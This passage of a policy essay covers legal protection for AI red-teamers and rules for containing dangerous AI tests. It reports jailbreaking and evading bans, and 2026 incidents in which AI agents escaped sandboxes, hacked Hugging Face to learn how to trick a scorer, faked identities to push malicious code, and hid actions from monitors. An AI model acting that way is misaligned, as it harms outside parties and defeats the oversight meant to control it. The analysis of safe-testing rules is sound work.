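Testers are less likely to face action under computer-crime law, but the penalties are heavier. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Federal prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. The ruling helps Ruth, who uses the same text box as every other customer, but the law on jailbreaks is unsettled. In 2024 OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

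Ruth might also face a claim under anti-circumvention law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue under it, and wilful violations for profit can be crimes. A developer might argue that its safeguards are such measures and that Ruth's prompts get around them.

### Good faith and how to prove it

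The usual proposal is a function rule that protects good-faith research, whoever does it. Most versions follow a 2022 policy in which the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Research qualifies only if the researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, designs the work to avoid harm, and uses the findings primarily to promote security or safety. IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition in its policy for outside researchers.

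Companies usually also require researchers to report the flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days.

| Element | Evidence Ruth could offer | How a dishonest person might imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A dated research plan, approval from her university's ethics board | Write a research plan as cover |
| Avoidance of harm | Complete logs, secure storage of harmful answers, no use of other people's data | Keep clean logs on one account and do the damage from another |
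| Use and disclosure | A time-stamped report to the developer, a paper that omits the working prompts | Report one flaw and sell another |

Disclosure is probably the best evidence of good faith, because an attacker who reports a flaw gives the developer a chance to fix it. Purpose is the hardest element to prove. The word "solely" is also a problem, because Ruth wants a doctorate as well as a safer model, and many security researchers hope to be paid for what they find.

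### The US charging policy and the Copyright Office

The Justice Department's policy gives Ruth limited protection. It guides federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing her, and the department can change it without new legislation. The policy refers to security flaws, and HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug-bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws), pointed out that it does not explicitly cover AI testing for other harms and asked for it to be extended to them. Ruth could argue that a prompt that defeats a safeguard exposes a security flaw. A student who tests the same model for racial bias would have more trouble fitting the policy's definition, though her research is less dangerous.

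Researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201. The US Copyright Office considers such exemptions every three years and decided this petition in October 2024. The petition originally concerned bias in generative AI, but supporters widened it to research on "trustworthiness", which covered discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. Opponents, including the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, objected that this purpose was "effectively without any limit at all".

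According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, was willing to consider the proposed exemption's broad purpose because researchers used much the same methods whichever harmful output they studied. But she recommended refusing the exemption because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their hosted systems, not from section 1201. The research also probably did not break that section. It was unclear whether a customer who sends prompts to a hosted model ever gains access to a copyrighted work. She also found that the supporters' proposed wording was flawed because it would have covered research done with the operator's authorisation, when the researchers' complaint was that operators withheld it.

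The refusal was partly good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the office's view, three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around request limits. Ruth could do all three with little risk under that section, but she would still be breaking the developer's terms. If she returned after a ban, the developer would also find it easier to argue under the CFAA that she had no authorisation.

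The Register suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The U.S. Copyright Office has since begun a new round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that on 28 October the office grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last in March 2027. The Register also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on medical devices, so the current exemption for good-faith security research should continue until October 2030. An exemption for AI research would remove some legal doubt but would not require a developer to restore anyone's account.

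### Portugal's law

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 added an article to the country's cybercrime law. Under that article, unauthorised access or interception may go unpunished if the researcher acts solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security (ThaiCERT, *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems*, 2025). The decree-law came into force on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm ECIJA.

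Portugal's conditions are more specific than those in the US policy. Researchers may do only what is necessary to detect a flaw and must report it immediately. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* lists forbidden techniques, including phishing, password theft, malware and attacks that overload a system. Researchers must keep any data they collect confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed. Even those who have the system owner's consent must report their findings to the national cybersecurity centre.

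A court can check most of these conditions, such as whether the researcher sent a phishing email or when she filed her report, without deciding what she was thinking. But the deletion rule may cause a problem in AI research, because the model's answers are both the data and the evidence that the researcher behaved properly. If Ruth had to delete her transcripts, she would find it harder to defend herself or let other scientists check her results.

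It is also unclear how far a law about vulnerabilities covers harmful answers from a chatbot. Because the law deals with criminal punishment, a developer could still close the account of a researcher in Lisbon who had met every condition.

### Safe harbours and their adoption

Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to solve this problem themselves by promising two "safe harbours". Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would waive the conflicting parts of its terms of use, treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and make no claim under section 1201. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate accounts penalised by mistake. Both would cover research on any behaviour the usage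 policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation.

An important condition for protecting researchers is that the company must not be the only judge of their good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both had policies that protected some security research but left the judgment of good faith to the company's "sole discretion". Under such a clause, a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection if the results embarrassed the company.

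The legal promise also has limits, because a developer that gives up its own right to sue still cannot stop a prosecutor. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for guidance and, where appropriate, protection from prosecution.

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). After reading an early draft of the paper that proposed this, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the limits of that phrase were unclear. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still urged developers to make both kinds of promise by contract, without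 waiting for legislation.

Bug-bounty platforms have tried to make adoption easier by writing standard terms. HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January to accompany the Gold Standard Safe Harbor it introduced for ordinary security research in 2022. CyberScoop reports that the new terms are meant to cover AI safety research and unintended model behaviour, which would help address the gap in the Justice Department's policy.

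Each organisation decides whether to adopt such terms, and the older ones have spread slowly. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by a maker of security tools, found in May that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard. The sample may not represent all of HackerOne's customers, but it suggests that a standard text alone does not persuade most companies to adopt it.

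Longpre and other researchers argued in 2025 that the reporting of AI flaws was neither streamlined nor interoperable. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Google's programme covered three of the four types of prompt attack it defined, and complaints about content had to be reported elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that some of these systems existed.

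A researcher may have to report a flaw to qualify for legal protection. If Ruth's Zulu prompts worked on four companies' models, she might have to file four different reports and decide each time whether she had found a vulnerability or merely bad content. The FLARE-AI tool lets her write one report and send it to several developers, flaw databases and coordinating bodies. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tool could give her a clear record of disclosure, but using it would not exempt her from a developer's terms of use.

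### Protection for anyone, or only for accredited researchers

The UK government is considering a rule by role instead. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Raywood (2019) reports in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* that NCC Group, a British security firm, complains that researchers break the law if they lack the owner's permission, even when they are investigating criminals, who are unlikely to give it.

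In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, reported in May 2026 that only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people had that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector.

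| | Who qualifies | What they may do | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy | Anyone acting in good faith | Test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Federal prosecutors should not bring charges |
| Portugal's law | Anyone who meets the conditions | What is necessary to detect a flaw | The act is not an offence |
| UK plan reported in May 2026 | Accredited British nationals | Scan internet-facing systems, personally, and stop on finding a flaw | A defence in court |

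Accreditation makes it clear who is protected. A police officer can look up a name on a register in minutes, and an accredited researcher knows before she starts that she belongs to the protected group. She also risks losing her professional status if she abuses that protection. If the law instead protects anyone with good intentions, every intruder who is caught has a reason to claim he was doing research, and prosecutors must find evidence that he wasn't. The Record reports that the government worries about giving malicious actors such cover.

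The case for protecting everyone is that accreditation is a poor guide to whether a particular act was harmful, since accredited testers can steal data and unaccredited students can find and report serious flaws. Many discoveries come from academics, hobbyists and small firms, who may be unable to afford accreditation. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the British government, said that a rule tied to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Critics in the industry say that the United States, France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have less restrictive laws and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting criminals as a result.

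The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, proposes a defence that depends mainly on conduct. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) says a court would ask, among other things, whether the benefits outweighed the harms, whether the researcher took all reasonable steps to minimise risk, and what she intended. This is fairer to outsiders but less predictable, because two judges could weigh the same benefits and harms differently. Portugal's list of forbidden techniques makes it easier for researchers to know in advance what is allowed, and still does not require a certificate.

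The UK plan would also give its few accredited researchers very little freedom. They would have to stop on finding a flaw, so they could not provide the proof that system owners routinely want before they act. They would also have to do the testing themselves, which would prevent a senior researcher from directing junior staff and leaves unclear whether she could use an AI agent. If the government wants the certainty of accreditation, it could let accredited people confirm flaws and give everyone else a narrower defence for scanning and promptly disclosing what they find. The plan may still change. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* reports that the government expects to make the reform through a forthcoming National Security Bill.

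None of these British proposals fits Ruth's case well. She is American, so she would fail the nationality test, and a defence for scanning internet-facing systems might not cover a conversation with a chatbot.

### Deciding on access before anyone can judge intent

A court could examine everything Ruth did over six months, including her logs, her report to the developer and her published paper. The developer's software must answer or refuse her prompt within seconds, and an attacker could send exactly the same one. She has reported nothing at that point, so the best evidence of her good faith doesn't exist yet.

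A developer can therefore keep a promise not to punish good-faith research more easily than a promise to allow it. It can block Ruth's prompts and still agree not to sue her or close her account. She would learn how often the safeguards fail in Zulu, but not what the model could do without them. To find that out on a hosted model, she would need a version with reduced safeguards, like those developers give to some contracted evaluators.

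Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect researchers' accounts. The first is to let universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers in advance, and hold those institutions responsible for misuse. This would suit Ruth, but it again makes access depend on a person's role, and the artist Midjourney suspended might have had no institution to approve him. The second is to review suspensions through a transparent appeals process, which anyone could use.

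Appeals can help a developer identify honest researchers, who have more reason to appeal than attackers, who may prefer to open another account. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking, and 50 belong to researchers. If 40 of the researchers appeal but only 5% of the other 950 users do, the reviewers will see about 88 cases. Researchers will make up 45% of those cases, compared with 5% of all the suspended accounts. But a researcher who waits a month for a decision may miss a deadline or find that the developer has replaced the model she was testing.

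A later review also can't take back an answer. A developer that wrongly trusts someone who claims to be testing for political bias can close the account with little harm done, but if it wrongly gives someone instructions for a biological weapon, that person keeps them even if a court later finds that he acted in bad faith. Developers therefore have good reason to require approval before they unblock the most dangerous answers, but much less reason to require it from people who test whether the blocks work and report what they find.

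## Rules on how dangerous tests are run

Approving a tester does not ensure a safe test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves) attacked real systems during tests run by OpenAI, the specialist evaluator Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All three organisations would have qualified as testers under almost any rule based on role.

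### OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests and other protections in its public products. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it also didn't use its monitoring of models' written reasoning in these tests. Most of the agents' harmful activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

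OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could all install software through the same internal service, and that service could reach the internet.

The warnings began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the service, and some used it to get online. An internal team noticed both problems later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

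On 8 July agents set up a new message board in the service and again reached the internet, this time through previously unknown flaws. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them along with weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, when agents broke into more of its own systems and set off an alert. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, stopped the tests and disclosed its role on 21 July.

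Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

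The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts, relying heavily on AI to analyse them. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

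### The incidents at AISI and Irregular

AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but AISI gave the agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have. It also had the models' cyber classifiers switched off.

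In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to real people to try to get them to run harmful code. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour, and found no serious harm.

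AISI had relevant experience. In March it had published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can escape from sandboxes, and on 21 July it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the institute had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some tasks were also nearly impossible. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that agents exceeded their authority in correctly configured runs too, so better tasks alone would not have solved the problem.

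The problem at Irregular was a configuration error. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued the attack. A newer research prototype stopped by itself, though later than Anthropic would have liked. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in an Irregular test, in which the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website.

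### Whether status predicts safe testing

A tester's status may still matter despite these incidents. Nobody has comparable figures for unapproved testers, who might have more accidents and report fewer of them. Once AISI noticed the problem, it acted quickly and published its findings, which an anonymous tester might not have done. Vetting also helps exclude people who intend to misuse a model.

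But none of these organisations intended any harm, and all of them employed experts, so the way they set up their tests mattered more. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The models and tasks differed, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the two organisations' competence. Much of the gap is probably due to AISI giving its agents open internet access. AISI could have prevented most of the actions by cutting off that access, without hiring anyone or changing its legal status.

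A rule on how tests are run, such as one requiring isolation or live monitoring, addresses this risk directly and would apply equally to government institutes and university laboratories.

### What the conditions would contain

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes. Testers would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Live monitoring of each test would block actions outside its scope. Designers would assume a capable model might exceed its instructions, and would limit in advance what it could do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the changes were in place and that most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, helped with the work.

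OpenAI has adopted similar conditions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now believes frontier models should have no live internet access during training. OpenAI cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. It also requires staff to monitor written reasoning in all tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

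The table below combines these measures with lessons from the incidents.

| Condition | What went wrong in 2026 | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service that could reach the internet | Whether a strong model can escape in a controlled trial |
| Limited internet access | AISI allowed open access; Irregular allowed access by mistake | The written reason for access, and whether actual connections match it |
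| Live monitoring | OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning; AISI could not watch its test live | How quickly staff respond to a staged violation |
| Sound test design | Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Proof that each task has a solution, and a safe way for agents to give up |
| Authority to stop | OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue | Who can stop a test, and who must approve restarting it |
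| Records | A fault in one environment affected several customers' tests | The model version, configuration and approval for each run |

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues for the last condition. If an evaluator discovers a configuration error three months after a test, its customers need to know whether the error affected their runs.

Some of these conditions make tests less realistic. A real attacker can download tools, so a model without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. Testers could reduce this problem by providing offline copies of common tools. Monitoring affects the results less, because software outside the model can watch for attacks on real targets without making the model refuse its assigned task. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach,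 though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes use a system of four biosafety levels. The level depends on the organism and the work, and it determines the equipment and procedures. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they use sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. Staff must follow the same precautions regardless of seniority. AI tests could have similar levels, based on the model's hacking skill, which safeguards are off, and what the model can connect to.

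The comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a virus, can search for flaws in the laboratory's containment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and a routine inspection might have passed it, but the agents found flaws that its staff did not know about. A test environment that can contain one model may also fail to contain its successor. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat the containment trial with each much stronger model.

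### Who could inspect a test

Outside inspections can find serious problems. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed.

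Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access similar to an employee's. Accenture is already Anthropic's business partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Government testers need outside inspection too, and AISI is working towards an independent review by METR.

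Existing US state laws do little to require safe testing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, but neither law sets a minimum standard. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is good. The Hugging Face incident apparently would not have triggered mandatory reporting in any of the three states. New York's financial regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules once the RAISE Act takes effect.

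Current proposals are mostly voluntary. The companies that signed the White House accord also pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Their forthcoming minimum standards for internal controls could include containment of tests. In October, AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent, which it plans to develop with industry. A government could make such practices binding by requiring a developer to pass a containment trial before running a dangerous test with reduced safeguards.

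### California's lawsuit and the EU's research exemption

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state can cite OpenAI's own report that staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and had let a suspicious run continue in June. OpenAI can reply that it repaired the weaknesses it had found and that the agents then used unknown ones. The state might answer that a company with those warnings should have expected the agents to find another way out, even if it could not predict which one.

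The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On those lawyers' reading, the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face would be exempt, even though it broke into another company's computers.

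The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun the model's general release two days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so Sol was already on the market if that release included the EU. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that stem from "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape.

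### Strict liability for tests

Victims of a test that goes wrong may also sue for damages. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. But US law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent. Negligence is difficult to prove when there is no agreed standard of care and the developer holds most of the evidence.

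Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to blasting and keeping wild animals, because some danger remains even when people take reasonable precautions. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable for AI conduct that would be wrongful if a human did it, as long as no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent.

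Weil wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless. The company disclosed the earlier warnings a month later, so negligence may now be easier to prove in this case. Strict liability would matter more after an accident without such warnings.

Weil acknowledges that the threat of damages stops working when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. He would require developers to carry insurance by the time they begin using a model internally. Because insurers will not cover the largest risks, he also suggests that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the uninsurable danger the developer created.

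Strict liability could also discourage useful tests. Under the principle behind the two state bills, Anthropic might have to pay for harm done by Mythos 5 in a test that AISI designed, unless AISI had been negligent. Anthropic would then have a reason not to give outside evaluators a version with reduced safeguards. A law could avoid this by making whoever controls the test environment responsible for containing the model, though a small nonprofit might not be able to afford the insurance.

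Strict liability also makes it more costly for a developer to admit that its model caused an accident. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the July attack from its own logs and found out only when OpenAI contacted it, so a less honest company could have said nothing. Legislators who adopt strict liability would therefore also need to require developers to report such incidents, and to set penalties for concealment higher than the damages developers might avoid by staying silent.

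## Scope-of-practice rules in medicine and law

Governments have reserved medical and legal work for licensed people for more than a century, while rules on who may test or retrain AI models are only a few years old. A profession's scope of practice is the set of acts its members may lawfully perform. Courts, competing professions and researchers have had decades to find weaknesses in these role-based rules, and some of the disputes closely resemble those over AI.

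### Titles, fields and acts

The mildest kind of rule protects a title. Under Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991*, people who offer health care may not call themselves "doctor" unless they belong to certain professions, including physicians, dentists, optometrists and chiropractors. Naturopaths may use the title, but in writing they must add "naturopathic doctor" after their names. A title rule helps patients find a qualified practitioner, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing the same work under another name.

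A stricter rule reserves a whole field for one profession, as New York does with the practice of law. The state's highest court has held that practising law includes giving legal advice to particular clients, so a person without a licence may not give such advice, even free of charge. One court found that a paralegal had broken the rule by using her own judgement to help a client fill out a form.

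A legislature can also list the hazardous acts and specify which professions may perform each one. Several professions can then perform the same act, and anyone may do work that isn't on the list.

| Design | What it forbids to outsiders | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected title | Using the name | "Doctor" in Ontario health care | Outsiders can do the work under another name |
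| Reserved field | Doing any of the work | Legal advice to individual clients in New York | It covers simple tasks as well as difficult ones |
| Listed acts | Performing particular acts | Ontario's 14 "controlled acts" | Legislators must keep the list up to date |

Many laws combine these designs. AB 2497, a 2026 California bill, would have redefined physical therapy and strengthened the protection of its name. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), a business could have described a service as physical therapy only if a licensed physical therapist performed it.

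### Ontario's controlled acts

Ontario's list of 14 controlled acts describes most of them in physical terms, such as performing a procedure on tissue below the dermis (the inner layer of the skin), giving an injection, setting a broken bone, delivering a baby, and moving the joints of the spine beyond their usual range with a fast thrust. Nobody may perform a controlled act while providing health care unless a statute authorises their profession to do it or an authorised professional has delegated it to them. Each profession has a separate statute that lists the controlled acts its members may perform.

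The list therefore combines a function rule with a role rule. It defines an act regardless of who performs it, and each profession's statutes then determine who may do it. This is narrower than reserving all of medicine for physicians, so a fitness instructor can give advice on exercise without a licence.

Acts that consist of talking are harder to define. In Ontario, communicating a diagnosis is a controlled act only if the patient can be expected to rely on it. Psychotherapy counts only when it treats a serious disorder that may seriously impair the patient's judgement, behaviour or social functioning. The legislature added psychotherapy to the list of controlled acts in 2007, but the provision did not take effect until the end of 2017.

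The Act also has a general clause, because a list can miss new dangers, such as treatments invented after the legislature wrote it. No one except a professional working within their scope may treat or advise others about their health when it is reasonably foreseeable that serious bodily harm might result. This clause is less predictable than the list because practitioners have to guess what a court would consider foreseeable.

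A professional can delegate an act without transferring the authority behind it. A physician, for example, could delegate injections to an unlicensed assistant if she follows her profession's rules on delegation. Some decisions must stay with the professional. The College of Respiratory Therapists of Ontario, which regulates that profession, states in its guidance on delegation that a physician may delegate performing a procedure but not the decision to order it. Professionals who delegate carelessly can lose their right to practise. *Guidance for Health Professionals*, a law firm's blog post, describes an Ontario physician whose regulator suspended her for failing to properly delegate to and supervise unlicensed practitioners.

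The Act also makes exceptions where a strict rule would do more harm than good. Anyone may give first aid in an emergency, and students may perform controlled acts under supervision as part of their training. People may give injections to members of their own household, so a father may inject his diabetic daughter with insulin, but he may not put a cast on her broken arm except as temporary help in an emergency. The Act does not apply to Indigenous healers and midwives who provide traditional services to their own communities.

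The government can add further exemptions by regulation, and has often had to. Ontario's *Controlled Acts* (1996), the regulation that contains them, has been amended more than 25 times since 2002. A precise list is easier to apply than a vague one, but it needs continual revision.

### Dry needling: the same needle in two professions

In dry needling, a practitioner inserts a thin, solid needle through the skin into a tight spot in a muscle to relieve pain or improve movement. Physical therapists use the same type of needle as acupuncturists, but describe the treatment in terms of muscles and nerves rather than traditional Chinese medicine. Both professions use the technique, and American states have disagreed for more than 20 years about which one it belongs to.

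In *South Sound Acupuncture Association v. Kinetacore* (2014), acupuncturists in Washington State sued a company that taught dry needling to physical therapists. A county trial court agreed that a physical therapy licence did not authorise inserting the needles. A trial court's decision does not settle the law for a whole state, and a legislator later asked the attorney general for an opinion.

The Washington Attorney General's *Physical Therapists* (2016) reached the same conclusion by reading the statute closely. The law allowed physical therapists to use "therapeutic interventions", followed by a list that included exercise, massage and manual therapy. Lawyers usually read a general term followed by a list as covering only things similar to those listed, and needling is not much like massage. Manual therapy meant treatment with the hands. A broad reading of "mechanical modalities" might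 cover needles, but it might also let physical therapists perform root canals to improve jaw movement.

The opinion did not decide whether dry needling is acupuncture. Nothing in the acupuncture statute gave acupuncturists the sole right to use solid needles. The attorney general also declined to weigh the risks and benefits, which he considered a matter for the legislature.

North Carolina's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in December 2018. The state's physical therapy board had told its members in 2002 that dry needling was a form of acupuncture, but in 2010, citing new research, it decided that the technique was part of physical therapy. It proposed a formal rule on training, which a state commission rejected because it thought the board lacked the authority to adopt one. The board continued to allow dry needling and defended this position in a 49-page ruling in 2016.

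The court upheld the ruling partly because North Carolina's statute defined physical therapy broadly, including "other rehabilitative procedures", and let the board fill in the details. The statute excluded a few things by name, such as surgery and the use of X-rays, but the judges did not think needling was among them. The board had also found that entry-level physical therapy courses teach 86% of the knowledge a practitioner needs for dry needling. The acupuncturists argued that a treatment could not be physical therapy if it was acupuncture. The court replied that the physical therapy board had no authority to decide what counts as acupuncture, and that the scopes of two professions can overlap.

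The two states mainly disagreed about how to read a broad definition. Washington's attorney general was wary of reading vague words to cover work that another regulated profession already did. North Carolina's judges read similarly vague words as allowing the profession to develop, and gave weight to its board's judgement. Neither approach required evidence of how often patients of physical therapists or acupuncturists get hurt.

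Ontario's list partly avoids this argument. Inserting a needle into a muscle as part of a treatment is a controlled act, whatever the practitioner calls it, because the needle goes below the dermis. Legislators still have to decide which professions may do it.

### What legislatures did next

Washington's legislature settled the question there in 2023 with a law that lets physical therapists use the technique if they first obtain a special endorsement. According to the Washington Legislature's *House Bill Report* (2023), the state's health department had reviewed an earlier proposal in 2016 that would have required a year of practice and 54 hours of training. The department found that the proposal did not meet the criteria for expanding a profession's scope, partly because it required no supervised clinical experience.

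Oregon's chiropractic board adopted a rule allowing chiropractors to perform dry needling, but the state's court of appeals struck it down because the board could regulate only what the statute defined as chiropractic, according to Willamette Law Online's *Assn. of Acupuncture v. Bd. of Chiropractic Examiners* (2014). In 2025 the legislature passed a bill that lets physical therapists perform dry needling. Acupuncturists argued that physical therapists had too little training and would be practising a primitive form of acupuncture under another name. The governor considered a veto before signing, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Signs Dry Needling Bill Into Law* (2025). Physical therapists may not start before 1 July 2027, according to the Oregon Board of Physical Therapy's *House Bill 3824* (2026). The board will begin meetings on the needling rules in February 2027.

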